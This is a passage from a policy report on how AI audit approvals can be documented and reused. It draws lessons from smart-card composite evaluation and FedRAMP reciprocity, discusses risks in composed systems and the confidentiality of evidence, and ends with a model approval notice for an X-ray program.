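Even the three reports in the fifth row mostly described arrangements with people hired to provide a human comparison, not with the auditors.

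These figures measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had checked it and explaining why. Auditors could therefore fill many of the gaps with a sentence or two, but they rarely have to. Of 21 laws, policies and guidelines that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for reports to disclose the auditors' access and resources. The sample is small, and some later reports, such as METR's on Mythos 5.1, disclose more about time and pay.

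Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that cards take time to write and that auditors could fill them in falsely. But writing a card takes little time compared with a review that lasts weeks, and a false statement about who paid for an audit is at least easier to prove and punish than silence on the subject.

### How smart-card evaluators reuse a report on the chip

Evaluators already reuse evidence for bank cards and electronic passports, where one company usually makes the chip and another writes the software. In a process called composite evaluation, they can examine a chip once and let several software makers build on the result, according to *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

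*Composite product evaluation and certification* (Joint Interpretation Library, 2024) sets out the current rules. The laboratory that evaluates the chip writes a detailed technical report. The evaluator of the finished card receives this report, along with the chip's certificate and user guidance. That evaluator checks that the software follows the guidance, tests the chip and software together, and tries to break into the finished card, but doesn't repeat the work on the chip. The verdict on each task can be pass, fail or inconclusive. AI reviewers could use "inconclusive" when a developer has refused them the access they needed.

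The technical report on the chip can be at most 18 months old when the second evaluator submits the full results of the attack tests. If several evaluations build on one another, the limit applies to the oldest report. Suppose a payment program runs on an operating system, which runs on a chip. If the operating system's report is three months old and the chip's is 17 months old, the evaluator of the payment program has one month left to submit the results.

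The certifier of the finished card can also demand a new assessment before the 18 months are up if attack methods have changed a lot. The chip's assurance level must normally be at least as high as the one sought for the finished card, and the final certification report must list every technical report the evaluators reused. SOGIS's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2024), the template for the technical report, requires a laboratory that finds a weakness in the chip to tell the chip's certifier.

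An approval can remain valid for some purposes after its evidence has become too old for others. In an industry paper, Eurosmart (2022) expected certificates under the EU's new scheme to last up to five years, but a new product can build on the technical report for only 18 months.

Eighteen months would be too long for many AI systems, since three of Facchini's four language models were no longer available for the same audit after a year. If each month brings a 2% chance of an unnoticed change that invalidates the review, about 11% of approvals will be invalid after six months and about 30% after 18. An expiry date limits how long an invalid approval stays in use. Voiding events, such as retraining, a new tool, a new group of users or a published attack that works, can end an approval sooner, but only if someone has a duty to report them.

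### Reciprocity in the US government

Under a policy called reciprocity, US agencies agree to accept and reuse one another's security assessments (DoD Inspector General, 2021). A programme called FedRAMP coordinates this for cloud services, including those from AI companies. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November Perplexity became the first company certified at roughly the old "moderate" level through the full version of a new, faster process.

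The policy published by FedRAMP requires an agency to presume that an existing assessment is adequate for uses up to the security level it covered. Each agency must still issue its own authorisation, and a senior official takes formal responsibility for the risk. The presumption holds only while the provider keeps up continuous monitoring. An agency can overcome the presumption by showing that it needs more security or that the existing evidence is "wholly or substantially deficient". If it issues a new authorisation, it must document the deficiency.

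The agency bases this decision on a package of evidence. Cloud.gov, a government hosting service, says in *FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process* that its package includes the security plan, the assessment report and a list of unresolved weaknesses, so an agency can see what is still wrong despite the pass. An agency that builds on Cloud.gov can inherit or share about 60% of the 323 required security controls. It must supply its own evidence for the shared controls and for those that are entirely its responsibility.

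FedRAMP (2026) published a preview of new rules for agencies in May. Bennet (2026) reports in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* that FedRAMP finalised its 2026 rules in June. Under the previewed rules, anyone at an agency can ask questions about the evidence, but only the agency's head or an authorised delegate can approve extra security requirements. Agencies must also read the provider's continuing reports and should review the other services the provider depends on.

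Officials don't always use the evidence they can see. DoD complained in a memo that its components "frequently do not evaluate the body of evidence" from earlier authorisations. DoD went on to order more reuse, so its main worry was probably that components were repeating work, not that they were accepting approvals blindly.

Access to the file also helps little if the file is incomplete. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, Microsoft for years could not provide the encryption documents that federal reviewers wanted for GCC High, its cloud service for sensitive government data. FedRAMP authorised the service despite a "lack of confidence in assessing" its security. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProPublica's description of a "buyer beware" notice that came with the authorisation. The notice was more informative than a bare pass, but it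 left each agency to judge a system that specialists could not assess with confidence.

### Why approved parts don't make an approved system

FedRAMP's policy also lets a provider seeking authorisation for a larger service build on another provider's assessment. This saves work in reviewing the components, but they may not work together correctly. Suppose the X-ray program marks its most urgent images as priority 1, and the hospital's scheduling software puts the highest number at the top of the queue. Both products could pass thorough reviews, yet together they would put patients with collapsed lungs at the bottom of the queue.

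Small risks in the components also add up. If a product has ten components, each with the 1.2% risk that remains after a deep review, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 11%, assuming the risks are independent. Faults in the connections between components add further risk.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed how the control software fitted into the aircraft without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the software's errors.

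Davis and colleagues looked for audits of how AI components work with one another, with their users and with other AI systems. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of these, 38 (65.5%) only proposed or described an approach rather than applying an existing method. Nearly 75% used internal audits, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Only six checked whether the connected parts were compatible, and four checked whether someone had clear authority over decisions. Some audits described as covering a whole system measured only the model. One audit of skin-cancer software, for instance, reported figures such as the share of cancers the model caught.

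The search took place in late 2024, mainly in academic databases, so it may have missed newer work and tests that companies keep private. It is better evidence that auditors lack an agreed method than that nobody tests whole systems. A buyer who receives a separate certificate for each component should still ask who tested the components together. Such a test can be much smaller than a full review of every part, as it is for smart cards.

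Davis and colleagues attribute much of the reliance on internal audits to outsiders' lack of access. They argue that AI companies should open their systems to auditors, as other industries do even though they also have trade secrets.

### Keeping evidence confidential

The main objection to sending so much evidence with an approval is confidentiality. A full report can help attackers, reveal trade secrets, and expose the test questions. Developers could then use those questions in training, which would make the next pass meaningless. But secrecy also has drawbacks, as the Dutch file on Tesla's driver assistance shows.

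| Option | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone's ability to check the review, including small buyers and rival experts | Trade secrets, unpublished attacks and test questions; perhaps some developers' willingness to be tested |
| Disclosure to relying authorities only | Most secrets, and the authorities' ability to judge for themselves | Public scrutiny, and access for hospitals and other private buyers |
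| Public summary that the reviewer must approve | Secrets, and the reviewer's findings from exaggeration by the seller | Any way for readers to check the reviewer's own judgement |

A reviewer-approved summary would have stopped HireVue from calling an unusual use case "representative". But it gives little protection against a weak reviewer, who may approve a flattering summary to keep a client. Disclosing the report to authorities works better, as long as they have staff who can understand it. The smart-card rules are stricter still. The technical report on the chip goes only to the evaluator and certifier of the finished card, and even the software's developer can't see it. Everyone involved receives the certification report.

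AI reviewers could divide their evidence in a similar way. They would publish the ten facts in the table at the start of this section and give the full report to authorities that rely on the approval. Few of the ten facts are useful to a competitor or an attacker. If describing a failed test would reveal an attack, the public version could give the number of failures and their severity without the method. Large private buyers could read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, but they could not then warn others about what they found. The developer should agree to these terms before the review starts, because it has little reason to accept them after a bad result.

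### One approval, written up badly and well

The maker of the X-ray program could describe its approval like this:

> Our program has passed independent certification. Tests on 3,000 X-rays showed 95% accuracy.

With the laboratory's findings and a few facts about the terms of the review, the notice might instead read:

> The developer chose and paid the laboratory, which tested version 3.1 of the program over the internet for ten working days. The developer declares no earlier failed reviews. The program passed because it caught 228 of 240 collapsed lungs (95%), and the standard requires 90% overall. It caught 216 of 220 on fixed machines but only 12 of 20 on portable ones. The approval does not cover children, because the sample contained only adults. The laboratory did not see the training images, which may include some of the test images. The approval lasts twelve months, or until the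 developer retrains the model if that happens sooner. It does not apply where a radiologist may take more than an hour to read an image. Regulators can get the full report from the laboratory, as can buyers under a confidentiality agreement.
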